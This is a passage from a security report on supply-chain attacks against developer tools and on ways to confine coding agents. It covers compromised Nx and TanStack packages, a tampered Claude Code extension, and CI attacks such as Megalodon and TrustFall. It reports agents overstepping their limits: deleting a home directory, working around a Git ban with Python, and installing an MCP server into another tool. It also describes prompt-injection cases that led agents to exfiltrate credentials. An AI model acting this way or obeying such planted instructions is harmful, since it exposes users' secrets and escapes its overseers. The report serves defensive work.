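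Two larger cases involved the build tool Nx. On 27 August 2025, Semgrep's *Security Alert* (2025) reported that malicious Nx packages had run a script during installation that stole cryptocurrency wallets and API keys. The script put the stolen data in a new repository in each victim's own GitHub account, and at least 1,400 people found one. This route is hard to block because developers' machines connect to GitHub all day. Attackers then used the stolen credentials to make victims' private repositories public. Some people received the malware through an automatic update feature in Nx Console, the tool's editor extension.

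In May 2026, attackers compromised Nx Console itself in an attack that began with packages from another project, TanStack. According to Nx, someone published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages within six minutes on 11 May. Just over an hour later, an Nx contributor installed packages while working on an unrelated project, and the malware stole one of their credentials. That project had a setting meant to hold back releases less than seven days old, but it did not stop the malicious package.

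A week later, on 18 May, attackers published a malicious version of Nx Console. According to NopalCyber's *Active Exploitation of Compromised Nx Console VS Code Extension*, it was available on Open VSX from 12:30 to 13:09 UTC, and Microsoft's marketplace removed its copy 22 minutes before Open VSX did. Nx Console had more than 2.2 million installations, but only those that received the malicious version while it was available were at risk.

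The attack apparently reached GitHub in under an hour. On 19 and 20 May, GitHub confirmed that a malicious VS Code extension had compromised an employee's device. Sophos reported that the attackers used the device to copy roughly 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories. They reportedly offered the repositories for sale at upwards of $50,000. The 3,800 figure came from the attackers, but GitHub called it "directionally consistent" with its own investigation, according to OX Security's *Breaking News*.

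Accounts differ on whether GitHub named the extension. OX Security wrote that GitHub had identified it as Nx Console. Kurmi (2026), in *Nx Console VS Code Extension Compromised*, wrote that GitHub had not officially named it, but that Nx's chief executive confirmed Nx was working with GitHub and Microsoft on the effects of the malicious version. The link is therefore very likely, even if GitHub did not make it public.

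In the third case, Cursor's marketplace distributed an altered copy of the official Claude Code extension on 29 October 2026. It was available from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, according to Reuters' *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* (2026). Cursor says up to 5,000 people may have received it. The attacker probably gained control of far fewer machines.

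Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) explains that the added code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension. It tried to set up remote access that would survive a restart and the removal of the extension. This failed on most Mac and Windows machines because the extension lacked the administrator rights needed to turn on remote login. The code also reported the names, but not the values, of up to 40 environment variables that looked like passwords or keys. The attacker could have used these names to decide which machines to target again.

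The listing was genuine, so checking the publisher would not have helped. Rojas (2026) reported in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* that the attacker placed the altered copies directly on the cache from which Cursor served its marketplace. Anthropic's systems were not involved. Early reports that the altered version also appeared on Open VSX seem to have been mistaken, since Cursor later said the attack did not compromise that marketplace.

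In an explanation that Le Monde Informatique's *Cursor : une clé volée chez Fireworks AI à l’origine d’une cyberattaque* (2026) dates to 13 November, Cursor said it had issued an access key to Fireworks AI, a firm that runs models for it, and that Fireworks had exposed the key. The key could only read one shared storage area, apparently in line with least privilege, but that area held records of coding-agent sessions. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* reported that some of these records contained credentials that nobody had removed. The attacker used those credentials to get into internal services at Cursor, including the one that controlled the marketplace cache.

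### What a developer's machine exposes

In all of these attacks, the attackers wanted credentials or lasting access to machines that hold them. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding exposed secrets, found an average of 150 secrets per machine in a sample of developers' machines. Help Net Security's *Attackers already know the secrets are on your developers’ machines. Do you?* reports that private keys made up 38 per cent of the unique secrets, and credentials for cloud accounts, identity services and secret stores another 22 per cent.

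The article warns against treating these figures as an estimate for every developer's machine, and it gives no sample size. The machines may have belonged to organisations that already suspected a problem, and a few machines with unusually many secrets could have raised the average. Some of the secrets counted may also no longer have worked. The number 150 should therefore carry little weight, but it is reasonable to conclude that an ordinary development machine can hold dozens of credentials, many of which its owner has forgotten.

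The access each credential gives matters more than the number of credentials. In the METR break-in, all the damage came from one stolen API key. Malware can also obtain secrets that are not stored on the machine. If a developer is signed in to a password manager or cloud service, malware can use the developer's own tools to get new credentials, which makes those tools confused deputies too. Nx therefore advised people who had installed the malicious extension to replace every credential that their command-line tools could have issued during the attack, as well as those on disk. Moving secrets out of ordinary files reduces what a thief can copy, but it does not help much while the developer's session is open.

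Coding agents store secrets in a new place, their history files, which record prompts, commands and their output. GitGuardian found many secrets there. If a developer pastes a password to fix a failing connection, or the agent prints a configuration file while looking for an error, the secret may stay in the history long after the task is finished. Code scanners usually miss these files because they are outside the project. The session records in Cursor's shared storage contained the same kind of material, so a secret can also leak from a supplier's systems even if nobody attacks the developer's laptop.

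Coker reported that the group UNC6780 collects stolen credentials for AI tools and sells them to other criminals. Sophos attributes the theft from GitHub to the same group. In that theft, one employee's device gave access to thousands of the company's repositories.

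## Limiting what code and agents can do on a developer's machine

Like malicious packages and extensions, coding agents usually run with the developer's full account access, and they can do serious damage without an attacker. In a December 2025 case described in @IT's *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」*, a user asked Claude Code to tidy up the packages in an old project. It ran a command that deleted the user's whole home directory, including the Mac's stored passwords.

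Several kinds of barrier can prevent this or limit the damage. Some are part of the agent's own software, while others rely on the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls every program's access to files and the network. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Barrier | What it enforces | What it still depends on | What it costs the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
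| Approval prompt | The agent waits until the developer agrees to an action | The developer reading and understanding each request | An interruption every time |
| Command allowlist | Only commands that match a list run without a prompt | The wording of a command showing what it will do | Keeping the list up to date |
| Operating-system sandbox | The kernel blocks access to files and networks outside a set policy | The kernel, the policy and the programs outside the sandbox | Little delay, but some tools fail until the developer widens the policy |
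| Container | The agent gets its own set of files and programs | The same kernel, and care over which folders and keys the developer shares | Rebuilding the working environment inside it |
| Small virtual machine | The agent also gets its own kernel | The software that runs the virtual machine, and care over shared folders | Start-up time, and a blind spot for security software |
| Separate remote machine | The agent has no direct access to the laptop | The provider, and care over credentials on the remote machine | Sending the code elsewhere and working without local tools |

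### Approval prompts and command lists

Claude Code originally relied on approval prompts. It could read files freely but asked before changing one or running most commands. A developer who studies every request can stop a bad action this way, but few seem to do so. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* put the approval rate at roughly 93 per cent, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put it at 97 per cent. These rates alone are weak evidence of inattention, because most requests are harmless. But users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code proposed, so they do refuse some things when they stop to think.

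The later article reports a more informative experiment. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring, and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been careless because none of their own work was at risk, and Anthropic was arguing for a replacement for prompts. However, CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026), a survey of 203 users, found similar behaviour. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61 per cent still often approved some kinds of action without a close look.

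More diligence would not fully solve this. Errico (2026) points out in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* that agents can take hundreds of actions a minute, far more than a person can review.

Asking for permission may still restrain the agent itself. In a study of about 7,500 runs described in Playtech's *O singură propoziție a schimbat comportamentul Claude Code*, an agent built around asking permission went beyond its instructions in 0.2 to 4.5 per cent of runs, compared with 5.4 to 27.7 per cent for three other agents, including Claude Code.

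Developers who tire of approval prompts can list commands that the agent may run without asking. In June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written such a rule for shell commands. Anthropic found that 5 per cent of the rules allowed any command. Another 43 per cent were broader than they looked because they allowed an interpreter such as Python, which will run whatever program the agent writes. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar rules among OpenAI's own staff. One person had given Codex standing permission to launch another copy of itself with every protection off.

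Lists of forbidden commands can be bypassed. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* cites reports of agents that could not use the Git command and did the same job from a Python script instead. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that such lists fail because the agent's software can inspect a command before it starts but can't see or control what that command then launches.

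### Sandboxes, containers and separate machines

An operating-system sandbox moves the check into the kernel. Before a command starts, the agent's software gives the kernel a policy listing the allowed folders and network connections. The kernel applies the policy to the command and to every program it launches, so a Python script cannot get around the policy by calling another tool. Macs have a built-in sandbox called Seatbelt, and Linux users commonly use a program called bubblewrap.

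A sandbox may cover only some of what an agent does. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands, while its file-editing tools, MCP servers and hooks run directly on the developer's machine. A container or virtual machine can enclose the whole agent, including its servers and hooks.

Containers share the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw could let code escape the container. NVIDIA recommends virtual machines for this reason, and considers the extra delay modest compared with the time a model takes to respond. OpenAI chose an operating-system sandbox for its own agent, Codex, and its *Inside the Codex sandbox* argues that many developers' laptops are customized environments that take work to reproduce in a container. A container also doesn't protect secrets that the developer puts inside it. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* warns that if Codex runs in a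 container with its own sandbox turned off, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including Codex's credentials.

Anthropic used a full virtual machine for Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, because it could not expect typical users to judge a shell command. The whole product stopped working whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent's main program outside and kept only code execution inside. Customers' security teams also found that their software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

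A remote machine protects the laptop, but an attacker can still steal whatever is on the remote machine. The METR researcher's agents were on a remote machine that also held the API key the attacker took. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex reduces this risk. During setup, it can use the network and any secrets the developer has configured. It then removes the secrets before the agent starts, and the agent works offline unless the developer allows internet access.

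### An experiment with built-in controls

*Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* tested whether a company could give developers these protections ready-made. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools and runs its commands. The study added controls to Pi, an open-source harness, to produce SHarD, which installs with one command. It compared SHarD with Claude Code and Codex, starting every agent in a mode that allowed all actions.

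The 23 tests covered four controls: a filter for planted instructions, a scanner for malicious "skills" (packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can load), a ban on deletion commands, and a kernel-enforced sandbox. A pass scored one point and a partial failure half a point. The table shows the percentage scores before and after the study added the controls.

| Tests | Claude Code | Codex | Pi, then SHarD |
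|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions | 66.7 → 66.7 | 61.1 → 61.1 | 37.5 → 44.4 (no filter added) |
| Malicious skills | 58.3 → 100 | 16.7 → 75.0 | 58.3 → 100 |
| Deletion commands | 50.0 → 100 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 50.0 → 100 |
| Sandbox | 58.3 → 100 | 50.0 → 83.3 | 66.7 → 100 |
| All | 60.9 → 87.0 | 45.7 → 69.6 | 52.3 → 78.3 |

The sandbox helped all three agents. Codex still scored lowest on the sandbox tests, probably in part because the added sandbox's network filter conflicted with Codex's own and never worked. The filter for planted instructions reacted to only one of the nine tests aimed at it and also flagged the skill scanner as an attack, so the study left the filter out of SHarD. Scanning a skill took about two to eight minutes, while the same tests took at most 30 seconds without the scan.

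The perfect scores rest on only 14 tests, which checked whether each control worked at all, not whether a skilled attacker could get around it. For example, the ban on deletion blocks two named commands, but an agent could delete files by other means. The experiment supports the modest conclusion that a company can distribute a working sandbox to developers who would never set one up themselves.

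### The three limits that matter most

A strong barrier with a loose policy may protect less than a weaker one with a strict policy. Three restrictions matter most.

The first is that the agent should not write to files outside the project or to any configuration file inside it. Some files in the home directory run automatically when a developer opens a terminal, so an agent that can edit them can run commands outside the sandbox later. Configuration files inside the project can do the same by defining hooks or MCP servers. NVIDIA recommends that only the developer should be able to edit them, by hand, and that the agent should have no way to ask for an exception. The harness experiment produced an unplanned example when the researcher asked Pi to install a malicious MCP server. Pi does not support MCP servers, so it searched the disk, found a copy of Claude Code and installed the server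 there.

Egress control, the next restriction, blocks outbound connections except to named destinations. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher running a security exercise sent an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt included ordinary setup steps and an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude followed that instruction in 24 of 25 attempts. Checks on whether the agent was following its user's wishes could not help, because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on network and file access would have worked.

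Network and file limits also depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) notes that an agent with unrestricted network access can send out any key it can read, and an agent that can change any file can escape the sandbox and regain network access.

Even a short list of approved destinations can let stolen data out. Claude Cowork needed access to Anthropic's own servers. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could give the agent an attacker's API key and have it upload the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload because the address was approved. Anthropic now checks that each request carries the session's own credential. Similarly, a filter that allowed GitHub would not have blocked the first Nx attack from putting stolen data in new repositories there.

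Finally, the sandbox should contain no long-lived credentials, so that code running in it cannot leak them even when it has network access. Codex lets commands read most of the disk, which may include API keys, because compilers and other tools need files from outside the project. The default block on network access stops a direct upload, but developers often need to lift it to download packages.

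### Credential brokers

An agent without credentials still has to do work that requires them, such as saving code to the company's repository. A broker, a small program outside the sandbox, can hold the credential and use it on the agent's behalf. The web version of Claude Code handles Git this way:

1. The agent sends its changes to the broker with a temporary credential of limited scope.
2. The broker checks that credential and confirms that the changes are going to the permitted branch of the repository.
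3. The broker attaches the real access token and forwards the request to GitHub.

The agent never sees the real token, so planted instructions can't make it reveal one, but they can still make it misuse the broker. A broker that forwards every request is another confused deputy, so it needs to check each request before forwarding it. In the METR break-in, a broker would have left the agent with no API key to hand over, but the attacker could have kept spending credits through the agent unless the broker also limited spending.

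Terok, an open-source environment for coding agents, is designed around brokers. Each task runs in its own container, and a vault outside the container inserts the real secrets into outgoing requests, including the key the agent uses to reach its own model. A firewall blocks other connections unless the developer has approved the destination. The agent gets a local copy of the company's repository instead of access to the original, and the developer decides which changes to pass on. A person still has to review the code, but can review finished work instead of every step.

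Terok's security depends on trusting the host machine, the container software and its own safeguards. Its threat model excludes the model's provider, although the provider can see the code and could send the agent malicious commands. The evidence for Terok is a working program and an argument about which safeguards address which risks. Its developers have not reported how it performs under attack.

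### When a trusted program uses a changed file

A sandbox limits what an agent can change but doesn't control what other programs later do with those changes, so it can work as intended and still fail to contain an attack. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that alters a code-formatting tool in the project's folder of installed packages, where the sandbox allows it to write. Git usually ignores that folder, so the change may not show up when the developer reviews the agent's work. If the developer's editor runs the formatter on every save, the altered tool runs outside the sandbox with the developer's full access.

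Containers and virtual machines have the same weakness if they share the project folder with the host. Codex therefore makes its own settings and Git's read-only, but it can't protect every file a program might run, because many of those files are the code the agent is there to edit. NVIDIA's answer is to run the whole editor, and everything it starts, inside the sandbox. With Terok's local repository, an altered tool in an ignored folder stays in the container when the developer takes only the reviewed changes. Malicious code within those changes would still get out if the reviewer missed it.

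### Whether confinement slows work

The main objection to these limits is that they make developers' work harder. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. Trębacz and colleagues warn that frustrated users switch to full access, which has no sandbox. This is a real danger, since by mid-2026 a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions were starting with permission checks bypassed.

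But a sandbox saves time compared with approval prompts. Anthropic found that its sandbox cut prompts by 84 per cent in internal use. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. Both figures come from companies using their own products, and a team whose work constantly needs the network would probably save less. Still, they suggest that the objection applies more to prompts than to sandboxes.

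Both companies now also offer a second model to review actions in place of the user. In OpenAI's sample, the reviewer examined the other 720 actions and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative to four of those, so the user had to step in three times instead of 720. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, its reviewer blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands.

These reviewers also make mistakes. In an earlier test, Anthropic's reviewer missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude overstepped its instructions. In those misses, it usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed. Trębacz and colleagues found that attackers could mislead OpenAI's reviewer too, and say it should not be treated as a guarantee of security. A reviewer is clearly better than a tired person clicking "approve", but Anthropic accepts that it may be worse than someone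 who checks every action carefully. A missed command can do less harm if a sandbox limits what it can reach.

### Current default settings

Codex and Claude Code now start with different protections. According to OpenAI's November 2026 description, Codex's standard settings for a project under Git let it write inside the project, except to protected settings, and read most other files, but turn off network access. Under OpenAI's earlier guidance, requests to go beyond these limits go to the user unless the user chooses the automatic reviewer. The export of activity logs is also off by default, so a company must turn it on to monitor its developers' agents. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026) describes two later changes: the sandbox now blocks forbidden paths on Linux and Windows that it might previously have allowed, and a popular shortcut for running without prompts is being removed.

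Claude Code relies first on its reviewer. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have used the reviewer by default, unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. Enterprise customers still had to opt in then, and as of late October Anthropic promised to email their administrators before changing the default. The sandbox is a separate feature, introduced in October 2025, that developers turn on with a command.

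Cursor and GitHub Copilot also have built-in sandboxes, according to *Agenten-Sandbox* (Cornelißen, 2026). A company that relies on any of these products should check whether the sandbox is on and what it covers, because a sandboxed agent can still run some of its tools outside the sandbox.

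## Shared clusters and automated build systems

A tool that moves from a laptop to shared machines often runs with nobody watching. Suppose the developer with the customer support conversations adds the fine-tuning script to the company's repository. A CI runner tests every proposed change to the script, and a cluster shared by several teams runs the training. If the tool used to ask for permission, it now has to assume an answer or stop, because nobody is there to respond.

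In many projects, an outsider can also start a job by proposing a change, and the runner that executes the job may hold valuable credentials. On GitHub Actions, a widely used build service, the commands come from workflow files stored in the project. According to StepSecurity's *Megalodon*, a single run can expose keys for several cloud providers along with all the project's stored secrets.

Coding agents now work in these systems too. *Threat Modeling the AI-Native SDLC*, by the software security vendor SafeDep, notes that an agent in a build pipeline has the pipeline's access to secrets and deployment credentials. An ordinary build follows a fixed list of commands, but an agent chooses its commands as it goes, so someone who reads the workflow file beforehand can't know exactly what will run.

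### The Gemini CLI advisory

Google's Gemini CLI asked developers whether they trusted a folder before it loaded the folder's settings. When it ran unattended, it skipped the question and treated the folder as trusted. OSV's advisory *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (24 April 2026) gives this behaviour the maximum severity score of 10.0.

The danger was greatest in workflows that used Gemini CLI to review pull requests, which are proposals to merge changes into a project. A stranger could submit a pull request containing a hidden settings folder with malicious environment variables. Gemini CLI would load these variables, allowing the stranger to run code on the runner.

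The advisory also covers a flaw in "yolo" mode, which lets the agent act without asking for approval. Owners could still list the commands they allowed, but this mode did not enforce the specific entries, so allowing only "echo", which prints text, in effect allowed every command. Google had recommended a strict list for workflows that sort strangers' bug reports, so owners who followed its advice did not get the protection they expected.

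Version 0.39.1 fixed both problems. Unattended runs now load a project's settings only after an explicit declaration of trust, and yolo mode enforces the list of allowed commands. As a result, some workflows that relied on automatic trust stopped loading their project settings until the owner declared trust, and some that had been running commands outside their list could fail silently. Google's official GitHub action installs the newest version by default, so some owners probably saw these failures without having changed anything.

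Owners declare trust by setting an environment variable in the workflow. According to Google's *Gemini-CLI Specific GitHub Actions (GHA) Trust Guidance*, they should set it immediately if the workflow handles only trusted people's work. Otherwise, before setting the variable, they should limit the agent to a few tools, such as reading and searching files, and reduce what its access token can do. For these workflows, Google also prefers reviews that a maintainer starts by hand.

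The variable therefore records that someone has considered whether the workflow's inputs can be trusted, but it does not keep untrusted inputs out. If a workflow that handled only employees' changes later accepts strangers' changes, the variable will still mark them as trusted. The advisory calls the variable GEMINI_TRUST_WORKSPACE, but Google's *Trusted Folders* documentation calls it GEMINI_CLI_TRUST_WORKSPACE. If an owner copied the name from the advisory, the settings may still not load.

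IBM made the same assumption as Google. The *Trusted folders* documentation for its agent, Bob Shell, describes the same default for unattended runs and advises owners to record their trust decisions beforehand.

### Claude Code without a trust prompt

The TrustFall study tested a similar weakness in Claude Code. The attack needed one press of the Enter key on a developer's machine but none on a GitHub runner, because Anthropic's official action starts Claude Code without a terminal in which the trust prompt could appear. The action also automatically approves the project's MCP servers, so the attacker only has to supply the file that defines them. In a test project, Utevsky planted a fake secret among the runner's environment variables. Within seconds of the workflow starting, the runner had sent all the variables to an outside address.

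Both tools relied on a trust prompt, which nobody is there to answer in an automated build. Google treated this as a vulnerability and made workflow owners answer it in advance. Anthropic declined the TrustFall report because it regards the trust prompt as the security boundary, but that argument doesn't cover a run in which no prompt appears. The owner did add Claude Code to the workflow, which Anthropic could cite as consent, but agreeing to run an agent is different from agreeing to run any program that a stranger may later add to a pull request.

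Utevsky advises owners to run Claude Code unattended only on code that someone has reviewed and merged, and to keep production credentials off the runner. A separate check should block any pull request that changes the MCP file until a person has looked at it.

### The Megalodon campaign

On 18 May 2026, attackers added malicious workflow files to thousands of GitHub repositories within six hours. SafeDep counted 5,718 malicious commits in 5,561 repositories (The Hacker News, 2026). According to Phoenix Security's *MEGALODON_CI*, the attackers used stolen access tokens or accounts that already had permission to change the repositories, so they did not need anyone to approve their changes.

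StepSecurity found that the campaign targeted projects with weak branch protection, the settings that can require a review before a change reaches the main version of the code. The attackers used author names such as "build-bot" and described their commits as routine improvements to the build. Their new workflow files removed the original build steps and let the job request identity tokens, which it could use to sign in to cloud services.

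When a workflow ran, the malicious code collected the environment variables of every process, cloud and SSH keys, and any text in the project that looked like a secret. It sent them to a single outside server. Most runners can connect to any address, so nothing stopped the upload, and the step finished without an error. Egress control would have blocked the upload. Many runners are deleted after one job, which left investigators with little evidence.

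The campaign also reached people who had never used the affected repositories. Nine of those repositories belonged to Tiledesk, which makes customer support software. OSV's *MAL-2026-4228* (2026) lists six compromised versions of Tiledesk's server package and advises anyone who installed one to treat their computer as fully compromised.

The totals count altered projects. Fewer projects may have lost secrets, because the code could not steal anything until a workflow ran. *Two GitHub Campaigns, One Weak Point* (Smith, 2026) describes two later campaigns, Gheist and Testmetest, in which attackers again used stolen developer credentials to compromise workflows.

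### Separate runners for outsiders' code

A proposed change should first run somewhere with no secrets and no influence over trusted builds. GitHub's pull_request_target trigger instead gives the workflow the project's own privileges, so any code the workflow runs from an outsider's pull request has those privileges too.

The attack on TanStack in May 2026, which led to the compromise of Nx Console, began this way. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), from the project behind a widely used framework for software supply-chain security, describes the steps:

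1. The attacker opened a pull request, and a workflow ran its code with TanStack's privileges.
2. The code planted altered files in a cache, a store of downloaded packages that later builds reuse.
3. TanStack's release workflow loaded the cache. The planted code read the job's identity token from the runner's memory and used it to publish malicious packages.

The cache carried the code from the untrusted job to the release job, so the two jobs did not have to share a machine. Changes from outside contributors therefore need a separate cache as well as a separate runner.

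### Credentials that last for one job

If a project stores a permanent publishing key on its build system, anyone who copies the key can use it until someone revokes it. Short-lived credentials reduce this risk. The build service gives the running job a signed token that identifies its repository and workflow, and a package registry or cloud provider checks the token and grants temporary access.

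This does not protect against malicious code inside the job, which can use the token before it expires. The attacker in the TanStack compromise did this, and Megalodon's workflow gave itself permission to request tokens. It is safest to let only the publishing job request a token, and to run as little outside code in that job as possible.

A stolen permanent credential can also undermine a short-lived one. Microsoft found that, in the AsyncAPI compromise, the attackers' pull request exposed the access token of a bot that could change the project's code. The attackers used the token to add malicious code to branches from which the project published automatically. The release workflow then signed in normally with its own short-lived job credential and published the malicious packages.

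### Review by a second person

Multi-party authorisation means that more than one person must approve a sensitive action. Requiring a second person to approve each change would have made Megalodon much harder, because an attacker with a stolen account could have proposed a new workflow file but not put it into use alone. The reviewer still has to notice the problem, and StepSecurity warns that workflow files get far less scrutiny than application code.

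According to Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, changes to most of the company's source code need approval from the owners of the affected system and from at least one engineer other than the author. Settings that Google supplies when it starts a program go through the same review, since a changed setting can be as harmful as changed code. Google says it often lacks equivalent controls over each change that outside developers make to open-source code.

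Coding agents make it less clear whether two people have examined a change. If a developer asks an agent to write a change and then approves it, only one person has been involved, even if the repository lists the agent as the author. A company that wants two people to examine sensitive changes should require approval from someone other than the person who gave the agent its task.

### Signed provenance and the SLSA framework

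After review, the build system turns the code into a package. Provenance is a verifiable record of where that package came from and how the system built it. A digital signature shows whether anyone has altered the record since it was signed.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets increasingly strict requirements for this record. They are based on the principle "trust code, not individuals", which in practice means checking a small number of build systems carefully instead of trusting everyone who can upload a package.

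| Build level | What it requires | Whom the package's users must trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how the package was built | Anyone who could write or change the record |
| 2 | A hosted build service that creates and signs the record | The service and every developer who can influence the build |
| 3 | A service that also isolates builds from each other and keeps its signing keys out of their reach | The service |

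The malicious TanStack packages had valid records that named the correct repository, workflow and branch. Several reports concluded that the packages met SLSA Level 3. The SLSA project disagrees, because the build system let one job alter another's cache and let the build reach its signing identity. The project has an interest in defending its own framework, but Level 3 explicitly forbids both, so a system that met it would have blocked this attack.

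Level 3 would not have fixed the unsafe trigger, and it cannot show that the source code is harmless. GitHub's current route to Level 3 involves using a shared workflow, so developers have to trust whoever controls it. A package's level does not cover its dependencies.

Provenance is also limited as evidence of who approved a change. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026), a paper on changes made by AI agents, warns against automatically treating a signed build record as proof of human authority or safety. The record can show that a trusted system built an agent's code, even if nobody authorised the agent to write it.

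SLSA suggests two other ways to catch an attack like the one on TanStack. Both workflow runs that published malicious packages failed, so an alert for packages published by failed runs could have exposed the attack within minutes. Independent groups can also rebuild a package from the same source on their own machines. If builds of that package normally produce identical files, a difference would show that something was wrong.

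### Google's check before a program runs

Provenance protects a company only if something checks it. Google built Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB) to check it on Borg, the system that runs programs across Google's clusters. BAB, the model for SLSA, was meant to stop an employee, or an attacker with an employee's account, from running unreviewed code to access users' data.

Each job on Borg runs under a service identity, which determines what data it can read. The people who run a service write a policy for its identity, and any change to the policy needs review as well. When someone asks Borg to start a job, the check works as follows:

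1. Borg's central controller asks BAB whether the program and its settings meet the policy.
2. By default, BAB requires a record that traces the program to its source code, and requires the code and settings to come from Google's main repository, where changes normally need review.
3. If the job passes, the controller issues its credentials and starts it.
4. If the job fails, Borg refuses to start it, even if the person who asked is normally allowed to run that service.

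The AsyncAPI packages had valid provenance but came from source code that nobody had authorised. BAB would have been better able to stop packages like these than a check on the builder alone.

BAB rechecks running jobs at least once a day, in case their policies have changed. In an emergency, staff can override the check, but they must give a reason. BAB then logs the reason with a reference to the exact code, and notifies both the service's owners and Google's central security team. An insider could misuse the override, but this would leave a record.

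Google found that enforcement worked better than monitoring. *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025) reports that Google's check at first only logged violations, and operations staff spent more time fixing problems than preventing them. Google now usually enforces the rules on new projects almost from the start. For companies with existing systems, Lees and Chuvakin recommend a short period of monitoring, followed by a rule that production code must come from an approved build system.

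These are Google's own accounts, and neither includes figures on attacks that BAB stopped. Google found BAB easier to adopt because most of its teams already used the same systems for storing, reviewing and building code. A company whose teams use different tools would probably find adoption harder, although Google has since extended BAB to other repositories and build systems.

### Models and training data

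Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB) fits ordinary software better than AI research. Google lets development jobs without sensitive data run under fewer controls. It also makes an exception for machine-learning code that researchers change too often for a person to review before each run, and uses other controls for that code.

Google's *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* describes how the company is extending SLSA to models. A signed record ties each model to the service account that trained it. If an insider later replaces the weights, the new file will not match the record. SLSA's higher build levels are hard to reach because training takes a long time, uses a lot of hardware and is difficult to sandbox.

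Long training runs also save checkpoints, copies of the unfinished model that let a job resume after an interruption. On a shared cluster, an attacker could replace a checkpoint and wait for the job to load it. Google's signing tool can sign every checkpoint to prevent this, but this option is off by default because the files are huge and signing them can cause delays.

CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry coalition on AI security, explains how to sign a model with many files. The producer calculates a hash of each file, puts the hashes in a single list and signs it. CoSAI recommends signing when training ends and again at publication, since an insider could alter the model in between. It also recommends that users check the files after downloading them and again immediately before loading them.

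A signature covers only the exact files the producer signed. Many people run quantised models, which store the weights with less precision to save memory. Quantising a model changes its files, so the original signature no longer matches. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls this a verifiability gap. Whoever quantises the model has to sign the result and link it to the original. According to the paper, NVIDIA signs all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue.

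Training data is harder to track. Google gives every version of a dataset its own identifier and records its hash, owner and location. When someone cleans or changes the data, Google recommends saving the result as a new dataset with a link to the old one. For the support model, this would link the weights to the exact version of the conversations that the training job used. The hash would reveal later changes to the file, but not a harmful example already in it when the hash was recorded.

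Google had not settled how detailed these records should be. It could record only a dataset's address, or it could record every example so that investigators could tell whether a model had trained on it. There are several ways to collect the information:

| Method | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Have the software that loads data and saves models record each use | Jobs may read or write files in ways that this software does not cover |
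| Search existing logs of file access | It is hard to match low-level file records to particular models and datasets |
| Make each job list its inputs and outputs, and block everything else | The company has to require every job to run in such a sandbox |

Blocking unlisted files gives the strongest evidence of what data a job used, because the job cannot use data missing from its record. Atlas, a prototype by Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller of Intel Labs (2025), combines monitoring of the training process with trusted hardware and public logs to make such records harder to falsify.

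With complete records, a company could apply a check like BAB's to models as well as programs. Before a training job started, the check could reject an unapproved dataset or a model whose signature did not match. This would also save the cost of training a model that the company could not use.

### Isolation between teams on a training cluster

Teams that share a cluster may work for the same company but still have no right to each other's data. SLSA's isolation rules for builds are also a useful guide for training jobs. A job should not be able to reach the cluster's own credentials, leave behind anything that affects the next job on the machine, or alter anything that another team's job will later load.

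Shared storage is a weak point. If every team can write to the same folder of packages or checkpoints, one compromised job can affect the others, much as one did through the shared cache at TanStack. Teams can share read-only copies of common files and keep their own work in separate folders.

Cloud machines can usually request credentials from a special internal address, and Megalodon's code tried to do this on the runners. On a shared cluster, a job that can reach that address may get permissions meant for the whole machine, including access to other teams' data. Operators should block jobs from reaching the address and give each job its own credentials.

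Google assigns permissions to service identities instead of machines because one machine may run jobs for many services. Only the people responsible for a service can start jobs under its identity. Under this scheme, the support model's training job could read the conversations and write to one folder of weights, while another team's job on the same machine could do neither.

These permissions depend on the software that separates the jobs. Virtual machines or separate physical machines keep teams apart more reliably than containers, and some tools, including Ray, need a separate cluster for each team. But expensive processors may sit idle when the team that reserved them has nothing to run, so this separation is easier to justify when it protects private data or weights that would be dangerous if stolen.

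### What logs must record

When something goes wrong on a shared system, investigators need to know which person, job or agent was responsible, but the most obvious log entry can mislead them.

| Who or what acted | What the log should contain | Why a simpler record can mislead |
|---|---|---|
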